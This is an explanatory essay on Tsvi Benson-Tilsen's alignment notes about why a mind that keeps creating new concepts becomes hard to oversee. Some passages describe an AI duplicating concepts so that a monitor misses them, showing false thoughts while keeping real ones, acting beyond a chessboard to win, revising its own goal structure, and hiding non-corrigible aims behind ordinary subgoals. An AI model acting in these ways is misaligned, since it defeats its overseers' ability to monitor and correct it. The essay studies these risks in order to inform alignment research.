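# Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's "The fraught voyage of aligned novelty": aligning a mind whose concepts change

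## The post and the ideas it builds on

"The fraught voyage of aligned novelty" is a set of research notes on AI alignment, the problem of building artificial intelligence that affects the world in the ways its makers want. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen completed the notes on March 11, 2023, published them on a personal blog and crossposted them to LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites for people who work on the problem. The notes concern a mind that keeps producing ideas that are new to everyone around it. Benson-Tilsen argues that an observer will find it hard to follow such a mind's thinking and just as hard to predict its effects on the world. "Fraught" in the title has its old sense of "laden", as a ship is with freight.

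Benson-Tilsen, who posts as "tsvibt", earned a mathematics degree at the University of Chicago and joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in June 2017. MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, known for mathematical work on how an advanced AI would reason and decide. The Foresight Institute's profile *Tsvi Benson-Tilsen* describes that work as research on the foundations of rational agency, including decision-making that is reflectively stable, meaning that a mind would keep it after examining and modifying itself. Benson-Tilsen has since left MIRI; Manifund's *Tsvi Benson-Tilsen*, a profile on a site where donors fund research projects, lists "former AGI alignment at MIRI". AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

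The post is a nested outline. Each main heading has a brief statement of its claim with bullet points below it, and the post ends with a short list of questions that Benson-Tilsen cannot answer. Most of the bullets rely on terms coined in essays from the preceding nine months. Benson-Tilsen warned in two of those essays, both from January 2023, that they are "more like research notes than exposition" and that the use of terms may change from one essay to the next. The post offers little more than a link to explain terms like "ectosystemic" novelty and "gemini modeling", so readers who haven't read the essays need the vocabulary explained first.

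### Minds, elements and possession

The basic unit is the element, which is any part of a mind's structure, such as a concept, skill, belief, goal or habit of thought. *Structure, creativity, and novelty* (tsvibt, 2022) lists nearly ninety examples, including algorithms, emotions, metaphors and drives. This breadth suits an argument about whatever in a mind might change, since nobody knows beforehand which kinds of element will matter. But Benson-Tilsen admits that, because the term is so broad, a general statement about elements may make no sense for some of them. For instance, minds create skills, but it is odd to say that a mind creates a proposition if propositions are true or false whether or not anyone thinks of them.

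The clearest account of "mind" comes in a follow-up essay of April 9, 2023, a month after the post. tsvibt (2023) explains the choice of word with a guess that things that have large effects on the world will tend to be integrated, with parts that share internal languages, pass information and correct one another's errors. The essay also defines a mind by pointing to whatever lets humanity reshape the face of the Earth; a mind in the relevant sense is "that thing but more so". A mind's effects are the differences between the world with that mind and the world as it would have been without it.

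The same essay comes closest to defining "aligned" as the post's title uses it. Benson-Tilsen's goal there is to create minds that have large effects specified by their makers. On that definition, alignment depends much more on how a powerful mind ultimately changes the world than on how it behaves in any one conversation. Benson-Tilsen deliberately leaves "agent" and "values" loosely defined. An agent is roughly a mind that pushes the world in a direction by choosing the actions it predicts will lead to worlds that score highly on some fixed criterion. The agent's values are the direction in which it pushes.

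Possession is the most important of these ideas for what comes later. A mind possesses an element when it can put the element to use. tsvibt's *Explicitness* (2023), finished eight days before the post, makes this more precise by treating possession as a matter of degree. A mind possesses an element to the extent that it can do the tasks that element enables in some mind. A mind can possess an idea without being able to state it. People walk without knowing how they do it, and Georg Cantor, the founder of set theory, made infinitely many arbitrary choices in an argument without noticing that this required a new assumption, which Ernst Zermelo later wrote down as the axiom of choice. A mind can also be able to state an idea but do almost nothing with it. For example, tsvibt can define every term in the Lefschetz fixed-point formula, a result in topology, but admits to not really knowing what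 the formula means.

If possession works this way, a mind's own account of what it knows will leave out some of its abilities and include some it doesn't have.

### The starting dilemma

In these essays, novelty is understanding that is new to a mind and does not readily translate into what the mind already has. A mind can get it by copying from another mind, as in most learning, or by creating it. A mind can also encounter novelty without acquiring it, as when someone who knows nothing about gears or how gases expand watches a car go by. What they have seen stays new to them until they understand it.

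An essay that Benson-Tilsen finished on January 17, 2023 connects this to the reason for building advanced AI at all. People want AGI because it would understand things that they do not. They might learn those things from the machine, or they might benefit without learning them, as someone who hires a plumber benefits without learning plumbing. Either way, the valuable part of the machine is the part its owners do not understand and so cannot easily check. An AI confined to ideas its makers already had would be far easier to oversee, but it would have nothing new to teach them.

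In the 2022 essay, Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that the premise might be false. Solving some large search problem, like playing Go well or designing a protein against an explicit criterion, might be all that humanity needs to get through the most dangerous period. A machine could do such a search without forming new ways of thinking, so the dilemma would not arise. Benson-Tilsen sets this possibility aside because no such problem is easy to point to, and the plans that do come to mind all seem to need understanding that nobody has yet. Many uses of AI also avoid the dilemma because they consist of work that people understand well and want done faster, so the argument applies to the ambitious uses.

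A voyage of novelty is the creative search in which a mind keeps gaining new ideas and ways of thinking. Benson-Tilsen sketches a hoped-for route in which the AI starts with structure that humans can easily understand or bound. It then acquires the structure that generates human understanding, then concepts new to humanity, then forms of thought new to humanity, until it understands whatever its makers wanted it to understand. Nothing guarantees that it will stop there. In a companion essay of January 29, 2023, tsvibt (2023) argues that a strong mind keeps creating as long as it operates, because using old ideas in new situations is hard to separate from making new ones.

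### Four kinds of novelty

Some new ideas disturb a mind more than others. In an essay dated January 10, 2023, Benson-Tilsen distinguishes four ways something new can relate to the mind that encounters it. A language is a good model for all four.

Endosystemic novelty fits into a mind the way its existing parts do. The standard example is a new word, which joins the other nouns or verbs and leaves the rest of the language unchanged. Diasystemic novelty changes the mind throughout, as a grammatical innovation alters sentences on every subject. Parasystemic novelty forms a new system loosely connected to the old one, as scientific jargon does within English. Ectosystemic novelty is outside the mind and not integrated into it, like a foreign language that a speaker overhears.

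Benson-Tilsen compares the difference between endosystemic and diasystemic novelty to motion in a space with coordinates. An endosystemic change is a step along one basis vector, so only one coordinate changes. A diasystemic change is a step along a vector that has a positive dot product with many basis vectors, so many coordinates change together, each perhaps only slightly. Someone who watches any one coordinate may see little change, although the mind as a whole has moved a long way. One example of diasystemic novelty is a new heuristic, such as "investigate boundaries", that a thinker comes to apply automatically to every sort of problem. Another is the change from writing algebra in words to writing it in symbols.

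Benson-Tilsen describes the four kinds as overlapping regions, and placing a case can take some thought. He doubts that the move from Newtonian to quantum mechanics is a good model of a mind whose basic concepts are replaced, though writers on AI sometimes cite it as one. Most people who learn quantum mechanics keep both Newtonian mechanics and their everyday sense of how objects behave, and use each where it works, so the new theory is parasystemic for them. Making a neural network (the kind of program behind most current AI) bigger is not novelty either, because size alone adds no new structure, though a bigger network may gain a good deal during training that a smaller one would not.

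Each of the four terms describes how a piece of understanding relates to a particular mind, so the same idea can fall under different terms for different minds. Suppose an AI develops a way of organizing its thoughts that lets it design molecular machines quickly. This is diasystemic for the AI because it changes how the AI thinks about many things. The engineers who receive the designs may be able to follow each one, but the way of thinking that produced them is outside the engineers' minds, so it is ectosystemic for them unless they learn to think that way themselves. The AI's overseers may therefore see only the products of the ideas that change it most.

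### Structure that humans can keep harmless

Because a voyage of novelty may be risky, Benson-Tilsen uses the notion of "hand-holdable" structure to describe where one could safely begin. Structure is hand-holdable if humans can, easily enough, keep a mind harmless while it explores and uses that structure. A piece of structure might qualify for several overlapping reasons.

The structure might not matter much. For example, an AI could know about an obscure species of grass that no botanist has recorded. No human could then follow its thoughts about that grass in full detail, but this would matter little unless the grass was the source of some extremely potent toxin. Or humans might understand the structure completely, as they would an AI's idea of a coffee cup if the AI thought and acted with respect to coffee cups just as people do. An observer could then use gemini modeling, which means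 understanding an element of another mind by running one's own counterpart of it in a similar mental context. tsvibt's *Gemini modeling* (2022) contrasts this with predicting how a tree will fall, where the observer represents the tree's weight and shape but has no working counterpart of any part of the tree. The coffee cup is an uncertain example, though, because an AI's idea of a cup may start out like a human one and later diverge from it.

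Humans might also isolate the structure by limiting the flow of information between it and the rest of the mind. Benson-Tilsen doubts this would work, because the rest of the mind may rebuild the same structure elsewhere.

Finally, the structure might be narrow by nature. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and shogi, is hand-holdable because it only plays games of that sort. No human can say exactly why it makes a given move, but nobody needs to, because the limits on what it does keep it safe. Science has no such limits. Scientists rearrange their own thinking to describe an ever-growing range of phenomena, and no one can tell in advance how far the results will extend. This contrast is the most useful part of the discussion, because science is much closer than chess to what people want from AGI.

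Starting from what humans already have doesn't guarantee safety either. Much of human thought comes from what Benson-Tilsen calls dark matter, which is structure that must exist, because its effects are visible, but that nobody can describe. The ability to model other people's minds is an example. In most people it is hand-holdable. In a much more intelligent mind, it would allow deeper and more widespread manipulation than any human society has had to deal with. An AI that acquired the sources of ordinary human understanding could therefore become unsafe before it had any ideas that people would find alien.

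The strongest challenge to the notion is a hypothetical nuclear bomb that someone could build in a garage from spare junk. Each idea in the instructions might be hand-holdable alone, but the whole set is not, because nobody knows how to enforce a ban on a weapon so easy to make. Benson-Tilsen concludes that hand-holdability may unavoidably be a property of a whole mind. An overseer could then approve each of an AI's ideas individually and still end up with a dangerous system. In this example, an idea's safety also depends on the society around it, since a society with better means of enforcement could tolerate more.

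Benson-Tilsen calls hand-holdability "not a very clear, refined idea", and one difficulty is that what counts as hand-holdable can change. When a person comes to understand a new concept deeply, another mind's version of that concept may become hand-holdable, because the person can now follow it. Benson-Tilsen does not think that designing an AI to avoid trampling on the goals of others should count as making its discoveries hand-holdable, because humans would then be relying on the AI to keep those discoveries harmless. The distinction is intuitively appealing, but the essay contains no test for telling the two situations apart.

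According to the January essays, then, an AI must go beyond hand-holdable structure to be worth building, and humans have no known way of going with it. In the March post, Benson-Tilsen makes two claims about such an AI. The first is that it gets harder to understand the further it goes, because it keeps changing, its ideas are alien to humans, much of its structure is not explicit even to itself, and what an observer learns about it may not hold in new circumstances. The second is that agency "comes along unannounced" with the novelty, so a mind that has gained a great deal of understanding will probably also have begun to push the world in some direction, whether or not anyone chose that direction or noticed it.

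## Why a growing mind becomes hard to understand

The first half of the post concerns an observer who watches a mind on a long voyage of novelty and tries to work out what it thinks, knows and does. tsvibt (2023), in *The fraught voyage of aligned novelty*, lists four obstacles under separate headings and leaves readers to connect them. Together with a claim from an earlier essay, they amount to an argument with five premises:

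1. A mind that came to understand far more than the people around it did so by creating ideas, and it goes on creating them for as long as it runs.
2. Some of the new ideas change how the mind works, so an accurate model of the mind can go out of date.
3. Many of the new ideas, and the thinking that produces them, have no counterpart in people, so an observer cannot make sense of the mind by introspection.
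4. Much of the mind's structure is unavailable even to the mind itself, so an observer will miss some of it.
5. A conclusion about the mind is safe only if it holds across the wide range of contexts the mind will later meet, and the other premises make such conclusions hard to get.

The observer will therefore find it hard to know what the mind is thinking or what it will do to the world. Benson-Tilsen claims only that this is hard, and describes several cases in which an observer can still draw firm conclusions. The argument is strongest if change, alienness and inexplicitness count as separate obstacles, because removing one leaves the others. For example, a mind frozen so that its parts stopped changing could still have alien ideas. Even if a perfect scan exposed every part, an observer without the right concepts could not interpret it.

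### A mind that keeps creating ideas

tsvibt (2023), in *A strong mind continues its trajectory*, supplies the opening premise. A mind cannot get far ahead of other minds by copying their ideas. If it does get far ahead, and if greater ability takes greater understanding, then something about the mind must be generating understanding that is new to everyone. When a reader asked for clarification, Benson-Tilsen replied that a mind which comes to understand a lot probably does so for some compact reason. That reason will probably still operate after the mind has overtaken everyone else, and will carry it much further. The step from "did not copy" to "created" is a real argument. The step to "much further" rests on the word "probably".

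It is harder to show that the mind's makers could not switch off its creativity and keep the rest. Engineers in early 2023 could do this with a neural network, which they made by adjusting it in many small steps. When they stopped, they had a fixed function. Benson-Tilsen accepts this, but judged that such functions lacked "earth-shaking capabilities", and expects a strong mind to be more like human science. Evolution produced the human brain, but science would continue if genetic evolution stopped, because scientific ideas now come directly from people's thinking.

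There are two reasons to expect this. First, nobody understands creativity well enough to program it, so any strong mind that people build will have found its own ways of learning during training, and these will keep working after training ends. Second, using old ideas blends into making new ones. A chess player who knows the value of bringing pieces into play early must still judge whether to block a bishop in a particular position to stop the opponent's plan. The scribes who developed early writing recorded new bits of speech with the symbols they had, sometimes pairing a sign for a word's meaning with a sign for its sound. These small solutions added up to new scripts, and Benson-Tilsen sees no clear point where the scribes stopped using symbols and started inventing them.

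Benson-Tilsen presents this as a suspicion with "some gestures at why". One weak point is that a mind might adapt in this way and then forget what it did, so that nothing accumulates. Benson-Tilsen thought this would be "delicate" and probably unnatural, but a commenter pointed out that neural networks already seem to do a good deal of reasoning and then throw it away. Benson-Tilsen answered that even when language models perform a task well, they leave out something crucial that people have to do to perform it. If so, language models are not a counterexample, but the premise is harder to test, because good performance no longer shows that a system is the kind of mind in question.

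### Neurath's ship

Otto Neurath, an Austrian philosopher, compared human knowledge to a ship that its sailors must rebuild at sea because they can never put it in dry dock. Benson-Tilsen applies the image to a mind that replaces its own parts while it operates. An observer may once have had an accurate model of how the mind's abilities connected to its effects, but the mind may since have replaced the parts that the model describes.

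Some elements of a mind never settle. In *Provisionality*, tsvibt (2023) calls an element provisional when it is right to treat it as open to revision, whether or not anyone ever revises it. A mind can approach complete knowledge of a fixed object but not of itself, because whatever it learns adds to what there is to know. Benson-Tilsen calls a subject that grows along with the mind in this way "noncartesian". To keep following such elements, an observer may have to grow in much the same way as the mind.

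Diasystemic changes are harder to notice because they affect many elements slightly. A strong mind can also apply its abilities to itself, and it will probably change whatever does not survive its scrutiny. An observer who doesn't know which properties can survive has little reason to expect any particular one to last.

One commenter on *Provisionality* objected that nearly everything is provisional and that it would be impractical to keep this in mind all the time. The commenter thought it more sensible to reason as usual and keep a separate caveat, "unless I'm wrong about everything". This is good advice for everyday decisions, but it is much less useful to someone overseeing a fast-growing mind, because the overseer expects large revisions.

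The more serious difficulty is that a mind's parts could change without changing its effects, just as a ship can replace every plank and hold its course. Benson-Tilsen gives good reasons to expect a creative mind to change, but says only that earlier models "might not stay valid", without saying how often a change in the parts would alter the mind's effects.

### Alienness

A mind on a voyage of novelty gains structure that people don't have themselves and have no theory of. Benson-Tilsen compares the human observer to an outsider who listens to set theorists discussing "HOD mice" and the "proper forcing axiom". The outsider can tell that the set theorists are reasoning, because they use words in familiar ways and draw conclusions from premises. But some premises go unspoken, so the outsider cannot check the reasoning or work out what matters most in it. If the set theorists discovered a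 powerful new way of thinking that first appeared in their work on sets, the outsider would not notice.

People usually understand one another through gemini modeling. Benson-Tilsen illustrates it with Alice, who usually eats Cheerios for breakfast. One morning she doesn't get out a bowl. Then she sees green bananas on the counter and goes to get the cereal. Someone watching can work out that Alice thought the Cheerios had run out, realized from the bananas that Bob had been shopping, and concluded that there were Cheerios after all. The watcher can do this because the thought "There are Cheerios in the cupboard" has the same implications in both minds.

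The context that the two minds must share is everything an element needs around it to be fully what it is. Genes depend on context too. A human gene in a mouse embryo can interact with other genes and contribute to the animal's body, much as it would in a person, but it can't do either in a machine that copies DNA.

Suppose an element E operates in a context C in the AI's mind, and an observer runs a counterpart of E in a human context C′. The counterpart is a good guide to E only to the extent that C′ resembles C. When other parts of the AI change, C becomes less like C′, and E starts to have different consequences in the two minds even though E is the same in both. A single change therefore undermines the observer's model of the changed element and of every element that relied on it.

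Suppose a function in a program totals an order and calls a second function to work out the tax. If someone changes how the second function calculates tax, the first will produce different totals, although its own code hasn't changed. A reviewer who understood the first function last week will now be wrong about what it does. In the same way, an agent that keeps its goal but adopts a different decision theory (a rule for choosing among actions) may pursue that goal differently.

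This is the best-supported step in the first half of the post, since it assumes little more than that elements depend on one another. Benson-Tilsen's claim about how large the problem is rests on tendencies. New ideas "tend to be" more and more alien as the mind goes on, and they make familiar elements less familiar by changing their context. A mind that goes very far also has to change faster than any human mind does, so its elements will suit a quickly shifting context that no human can provide.

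Better instruments would not remove this obstacle. In *Koan divining alien datastructures from RAM activations*, a later dialogue by Benson-Tilsen, a character named Green studies a computer's working memory and tries to discover what a hash table is. A hash table stores each item at a location that the program computes by scrambling the item's label. The pattern in memory depends on the data and can change between runs even with the same data. An expert on hashing might sometimes recognize it, but Green lacks the concept and does not know what to look for.

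The dialogue also gives a reason to hope that observers could acquire some of an AI's concepts by working on the problems those concepts solve, just as people who work with computers will eventually invent useful ideas like hash tables for themselves. In the essay on explicitness, tsvibt adds that a well-connected element is easier for other minds to model, because the range of its possible connections is the same for everyone. That might fail if two minds' languages of thought kept diverging, and observers would still have to learn roughly as fast as the AI does.

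### Inexplicitness

An element of a mind is explicit to the extent that it is available to relate to other elements whenever suitable. New ideas start out inexplicit. The parts of a mind that generate its abilities seem to stay inexplicit more than other parts do, although Benson-Tilsen doesn't know why, or even whether this is true.

Benson-Tilsen then argues that structure that is unavailable within a mind "tends to also be unavailable" to someone outside it. This tendency has clear exceptions. For example, linguists can state rules of grammar that native speakers follow but cannot describe. Still, two obvious ways around the problem do not work well. People can know how to produce a mind without knowing how it thinks, just as a full account of evolution would not explain how scientists reason. They can also ask the mind, but even an honest mind cannot report what is unavailable to it.

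tsvibt (2022), in *The conceptual Doppelgänger problem*, describes a kind of inexplicitness that should worry overseers in particular. A mind may understand the same thing through several separate elements, so an observer who has found one of them does not know everything that the mind understands about it. Suppose that an overseer monitors an AI for plans that involve a coffee cup. The AI could calculate how to move an object of a certain density and shape without ever using its concept of a coffee cup. Human thought contains similar duplicates. People had separate ideas of the Morning Star and the Evening Star before they realized that both were the same object. Politicians may have one idea of an issue for press conferences and another for making decisions about it.

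An overseer could look for duplicates by searching for anything that shares much information with the known concept. According to *The conceptual Doppelgänger problem*, this might catch an AI that displayed false thoughts while keeping a matching set of real ones. It would be less likely to find a duplicate that was partial, spread through many other skills, or rebuilt from simpler parts whenever the AI needed it. Punishing the AI for thinking about a subject could worsen the problem, because the AI would by default find other ways to understand the same part of the world. Benson-Tilsen gives reasons to expect this but no experimental evidence.

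Duplicates would matter much less in a mind that kept a good index of which elements deal with what, because an observer who found one duplicate could find the others. Benson-Tilsen thinks a mind this well organized is improbable. Different combinations of elements can do overlapping work even when no single element matches another, just as programmers can write the same function with different building blocks.

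The damage also grows with time, because a growing mind keeps adding elements that can connect with its old ones, so any list of what it can do goes out of date. Benson-Tilsen knows that a plumber can fix a bad shutoff valve but cannot soundproof a room. A customer needs to know no more than that, but it covers only what the plumber's knowledge is useful for now. If the plumber took up acoustics, their knowledge of pipes might turn out to be useful for soundproofing, and a customer who did not know how plumbing works could not have foreseen this.

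### Noncomprehensiveness

Benson-Tilsen uses "comprehend" to mean knowing an element well enough that some conclusions about it will hold across a very wide range of future contexts. An observer can comprehend an element without knowing most of its details. But a model that has been right in a hundred contexts does not count as comprehension if it fails in another that the mind will probably reach.

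The history of group theory shows how a good understanding of an idea can become inadequate as the idea develops. Évariste Galois studied the ways of permuting a polynomial's roots that preserve the algebraic relations among them, and used these to determine when the equation is solvable. Felix Klein studied the transformations of a geometric space that preserve its structure. Both used groups, but each thought of them in terms of the particular things being transformed. Once mathematicians made the common structure explicit, they could prove general results that applied to both. Someone who understood both bodies of work, each in its own terms, could not easily have inferred the later theory from them. An AI with two unconnected ways of handling the same subject may likewise become more capable by unifying them, and an observer who has noticed only one will not expect it.

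Several features of a strong mind make it even harder to understand. Almost any element can affect what the mind does next, so predicting a specific action requires some understanding of the whole mind. When a mind modifies itself by a process nobody understands, by default nobody understands the result either, and the gap in the observer's understanding grows if that result helps create further ideas. Benson-Tilsen says that provisional elements, noncartesian elements and elements that combine many inputs each "tend" to escape comprehension. Benson-Tilsen gives examples of these claims but doesn't estimate how often they hold.

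The difficulty extends to plans that people see in advance. *Strong uncontainability*, an encyclopedia entry that the post links to, describes someone from the tenth century who receives an exact blueprint of an air conditioner. They would not expect it to cool a house, because they would not know how pressure affects temperature. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, connects the unpredictability of AI with Rice's theorem, which rules out any general procedure for deciding whether a program will show a given nontrivial behavior. But the theorem does not prevent people from proving things about a particular program, especially one they designed with the proof in mind.

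### What an observer can still conclude

Some conclusions about what a mind can do require no understanding of the mind. *Strong uncontainability* gives the example that even an arbitrarily intelligent agent should not be able to turn lead into gold using ordinary chemistry, because people know the rules of chemistry so well. Benson-Tilsen's post concentrates on guarantees that come from some feature of the mind itself.

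A search with a unique, verifiable answer is one such case. Suppose a program must find the prime factors of a large number. Only one set of factors is correct, and anyone can check it by confirming that each factor is prime and multiplying them together, so the user can ignore how the program found it. Machine-checked mathematical proofs offer a similar assurance. Uniqueness matters because, if many answers would pass the check, the program could choose among them to serve some other purpose. Benson-Tilsen refers here to the "X-and-only-X" problem: it may be easy to check that a result does X, and much harder to check that the system optimized it for X and nothing else. Even a unique answer protects the user only if the program is implemented perfectly, so that the search affects the world only through its answer.

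A simple program that plays perfect chess considers far more positions than any person could follow. But people can be sure that it will win from any winning position and have no other effects, because they understand the short program that directs the search. Benson-Tilsen adds the condition that the opponent is not trying to make something else happen. A real game of chess offers many options beyond the legal moves. *Real is rich*, another encyclopedia entry, lists bribing the opponent, drugging them and moving pieces while they are not looking. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, by Yudkowsky (2015), uses the example of tic-tac-toe. The best player in the world can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategy, but an AI that could turn its own circuits into a radio might get online and pay a bystander to punch its opponent. The guarantee for the chess program therefore holds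 only if the program has no means or reason to act beyond the board.

An observer can predict a result while knowing less about the method. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Belief in intelligence* gives the example of Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion. A weak player would guess the same next move for Kasparov as for an ordinary grandmaster, but should still expect Kasparov to beat the grandmaster, because the weak player knows that Kasparov wants to win and is very good at it. Similarly, a visitor to an unfamiliar city can be confident of reaching the airport in a friend's car without knowing any of the turns in advance. One commenter saw nothing strange in this, since a thermostat also makes a room's temperature predictable even when nobody can say exactly when the heating will come on. In each case, the prediction depends on knowing the goal and having good evidence that the system can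 achieve it. An observer who knows only that Kasparov wants to win a game can predict little about what he will do after it ends.

An observer can also know something about a mind's beliefs without knowing what they are. Suppose a mind will do Z if it believes a proposition P, and A if it believes not-P. The observer may have no idea which the mind will do, but can expect its probabilities to satisfy p(P) ≈ 1 − p(¬P). If this constraint holds, the observer can rule out some foolish bets. A mind that gave both P and not-P a probability of 0.7 would pay 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if P is true, and another 70 cents for one that pays a dollar if P is false. It would spend $1.40 to get back exactly one dollar. But the constraint applies only while the mind thinks in terms of P. Benson-Tilsen also notes that many elements influence whether the conditions for such regularities hold,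 so changes in many places could undo them.

The most useful guarantee would be knowing that an agent fundamentally wants X and nothing else. The observer might be unable to predict any of the agent's actions or follow any of its new ideas, but could still conclude that it will use them all to pursue X. The agent's growth would not weaken this conclusion and, if anything, would make X more likely. Benson-Tilsen says that the observer knows what the agent fundamentally wants only "by assumption", and the post contains no method for finding it out.

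Even a correct conclusion of this kind might not last. If a mind wants something, some of its structure, such as its decision theory, must direct its abilities toward that end. Benson-Tilsen calls this structure the "telophore" and argues that any optimization within the mind has an incentive to change it, because it does so much to determine the mind's ultimate effects. After such a change, the observer's account of what the agent wants could be wrong. But an agent that already wants only X has good reason to protect the structure that keeps it aimed at X, so the danger is greater in a mind that has not yet settled on what it wants.

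## Why new understanding may bring new aims, and what research that favors

In the second half of the post, Benson-Tilsen explains why it is hard to know what a growing mind ultimately wants. Agency tends to come with new understanding, and nobody has a clear enough idea of "values" to say what determines the direction in which a mind pushes the world, or how to choose that direction. Much of the argument comes from essays written before and after the post.

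### Why agency comes with novelty

To gain a lot of new understanding, a mind has to investigate in situations that nobody prepared it for. It has to choose questions, notice when an approach is failing and find the means to try another. An agent pursuing any goal does much the same. Benson-Tilsen suggests that autonomous investigation "maybe can't be separated out from agency".

Agents are also good at finding the ideas that people would most like to have. An agent free to explore any domain will discover ideas that help with almost any goal, and many of these would help people too. Benson-Tilsen's example is the idea of truth in general as a subject to investigate. But the post leaves open what other kinds of system might find such ideas, so this argument better supports the claim that agency is a convenient way to get novelty than the claim that it is the only way.

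Benson-Tilsen doubts that people can take an AI's ideas without the agent that produced them. The process that makes a mind's ideas usable by people is not separate from the process that generates them, and generating them involves some agency. The argument is more convincing when people depend on the AI to apply its ideas for them than when they come to understand the ideas fully, since a reader can use a published proof without help from its author.

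The post also claims, in one line, that "a little bit of strategicness" can turn a mind that understands a lot into one that reshapes the world. An essay Benson-Tilsen finished in October 2022 helps to explain why. Understanding gained for one purpose can be used for others. Scientists who were curious about radioactive material and hoped for abundant energy produced knowledge that also made nuclear weapons possible. A mind that already has the knowledge only has to start using it for a new goal.

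### Ideas that the rest of a mind cannot check

The same 2022 essay describes a more specific mechanism. Suppose one part of a mind understands some subject X. The other parts can use this understanding only in a form they can handle, such as a prediction, a recommendation or a plan. Because they don't understand X, they can't confirm that the answer they get is neutral. Similarly, when a company director relies on a tax adviser, several schemes may be legal, and the director can't tell whether the adviser's own preferences influenced the choice among them.

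A mind could check an idea by rediscovering it, for example by working out Kirchhoff's laws of current and voltage from its own observations of circuits. But rediscovery takes a lot of work, and a body of understanding may involve free choices that spot checks don't settle. Two versions of that understanding could then pass every check and still steer the mind differently.

This shows that new understanding can bring new influence, but not that it brings a new goal. Benson-Tilsen's 2022 essay uses "values" very broadly, for almost any way that one element controls others, and a biased recommendation need not serve any lasting aim. To connect influence to agency, the essay also claims that ideas have meaning and develop only within something that investigates and applies them. On that view, if new ideas arrive faster than the existing agent can absorb them, some other agency must be investigating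 and applying them.

The agent therefore risks value drift if it fully absorbs the new understanding, but if it keeps the understanding separate, it may have to contend with a second agency whose aims differ from its own. Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction, illustrates the second danger. It considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to simpler ones. Some of those programs might contain agents, which is why tsvibt warns that the method "may give malignant outputs".

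One solution Benson-Tilsen considers is for the agent to follow a recommendation only when its consequences are unambiguous in the agent's old terms. This might work for modest advances, but it would rule out many actions that can be described only with the new ideas. Benson-Tilsen guesses that absorbing new understanding is desirable, and that alignment is mainly the problem of how to do it.

### Why values are murky

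In *Ah Motiva 2*, tsvibt (2025) argues that human values are not separate from the rest of the mind. If so, they are harder to protect than separate values would be. Liking blueberries requires knowing what they are, which takes eyes and hands that can find them and pick them up. Friendship consists partly of habits of attention, such as noticing the friend in a crowded street. Someone who lost every memory and habit connected with a friend might still feel warmth for a moment on seeing them, but the feeling would probably fade.

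Benson-Tilsen concludes that human values are diasystemic, because each consists of aspects of many other elements. A more cleanly designed mind might keep its values separate, but Benson-Tilsen is unsure, because a value has to refer to something in the world, and that thing may turn out to be different from what the mind first supposed. If values and understanding cannot be separated, whatever makes a growing mind's understanding hard to follow also makes its values hard to follow.

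Behavior may not reveal the values either. Almost any ambitious goal is easier with more knowledge, more resources and the trust of the people nearby, so minds with very different ultimate ends may pursue the same subgoals at first. If two kinds of mind are equally likely to take some step, seeing a mind take it is no evidence of which kind it is. The same subgoals could also hide whether a mind has an ultimate end of its own or is corrigible, meaning that it serves people and accepts their correction.

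This matters most if the voyage requires a lot of autonomy. The mind will then travel far without correction, so before it sets out, people need to know what its ultimate ends are and that they are stable.

### How a discovery can reverse a choice

An invented example shows how a mind can change what it does without anyone tampering with its goals. A medical AI assigns a value of 1 to outcome A, in which a patient has no symptoms, and 0 to outcome B, in which the symptoms continue. Drug p produces A with probability 0.9 and drug q with probability 0.6, so the AI chooses p.

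The AI then learns that "no symptoms" covers two conditions. In A1 the infection is gone, and in A2 it is still present. Whenever drug p works, it produces A2, and whenever drug q works, it produces A1. The original instruction, that A is worth 1, does not determine the worth of A1 or A2.

| What keeps its value of 1 | Score of p | Score of q | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both A1 and A2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | p |
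| Only A1 | 0 | 0.6 | q |
| Only A2 | 0.9 | 0 | p |

More generally, if A1 is worth v₁ and A2 is worth v₂, the AI prefers q when 0.6v₁ > 0.9v₂, that is, when v₂ is less than two-thirds of v₁. An overseer who had checked both the AI's values and its predictions would have expected it to choose p. But most doctors would want the choice to change, so a general ban on such revisions would be a poor safeguard.

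Peter de Blanc, at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), studied this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An ontology is an agent's model of what its world contains. If the agent's goal refers to things in that model, adopting a new model may leave the goal undefined. An agent could avoid this by pursuing a signal from its sensors, but de Blanc found that unsatisfactory because the agent's builders care about the world, and the signal is only a proxy for it.

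De Blanc proposes translating the new model back into the old one. Suppose U gives the value of each old state. The method finds a function φ that maps each new state to a probability distribution over old states, so the value of a new state s is the average of U over φ(s). It also finds a function in the other direction, and chooses the pair so that each model reproduces as closely as possible the other's predictions about how states change after each action and what the agent will sense.

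In de Blanc's test, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right end. It can tell only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. The best translation from ten runs with random starting points matched each end with the corresponding old end and split the new middle position about equally between the two old interior ones. The right end kept its value of 1 and every other position was worth 0, as most people would expect.

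This kind of translation would probably work less well in the medical case. It would tend to match both A1 and A2 with "no symptoms", the state they most resemble in the old model. Both would be worth 1, and the AI would keep choosing the drug that leaves the infection in place. The method preserves the old instruction but contains no information about why anyone wanted the symptoms to stop. De Blanc presented it as an ad hoc first attempt, limited to models with finitely many states and impractical for large ones.

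Values can also change when the old concepts still work. *Value systematization* describes an agent that learns to represent its previous values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. A medical AI that valued low fever and freedom from pain might come to treat both as cases of health, and then pursue health in ways its makers had not considered.

Both the medical example and de Blanc's method assume the agent has an explicit list of what each outcome is worth. If a mind's values are spread through its understanding, it may have no such list to translate.

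### What determines a mind's effects?

A month after the post, tsvibt (2023) asked the more basic question of what determines which effects a mind has. The question concerns final effects, because a mind may later undo the intermediate steps it took toward a goal.

A mind's circuits and experiences together cause everything it does, so a full list of them would be a correct explanation, but it would not tell anyone how to choose the mind's effects. Similarly, someone who asks why you moved your hand wants to hear that you were trying to snap your fingers, which a record of your neurons would not tell them. People could instead run the mind and adjust it by trial and error, but they cannot test every case even for a simple program that sorts lists.

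A useful answer would identify something within the mind that determines its final effects whatever the rest of the mind is doing. It would have to be compact enough for people to work with and concern things they care about, which probably rules out individual neurons or transistors. It would have to survive the mind's changes to itself, and people would need to know that it did determine the effects. Benson-Tilsen suggests that it could be a virtue the mind holds to, a criterion for action or a self-reinforcing tendency; it need not be an object like a box with a utility function inside. There may be no compact answer, at least for some minds.

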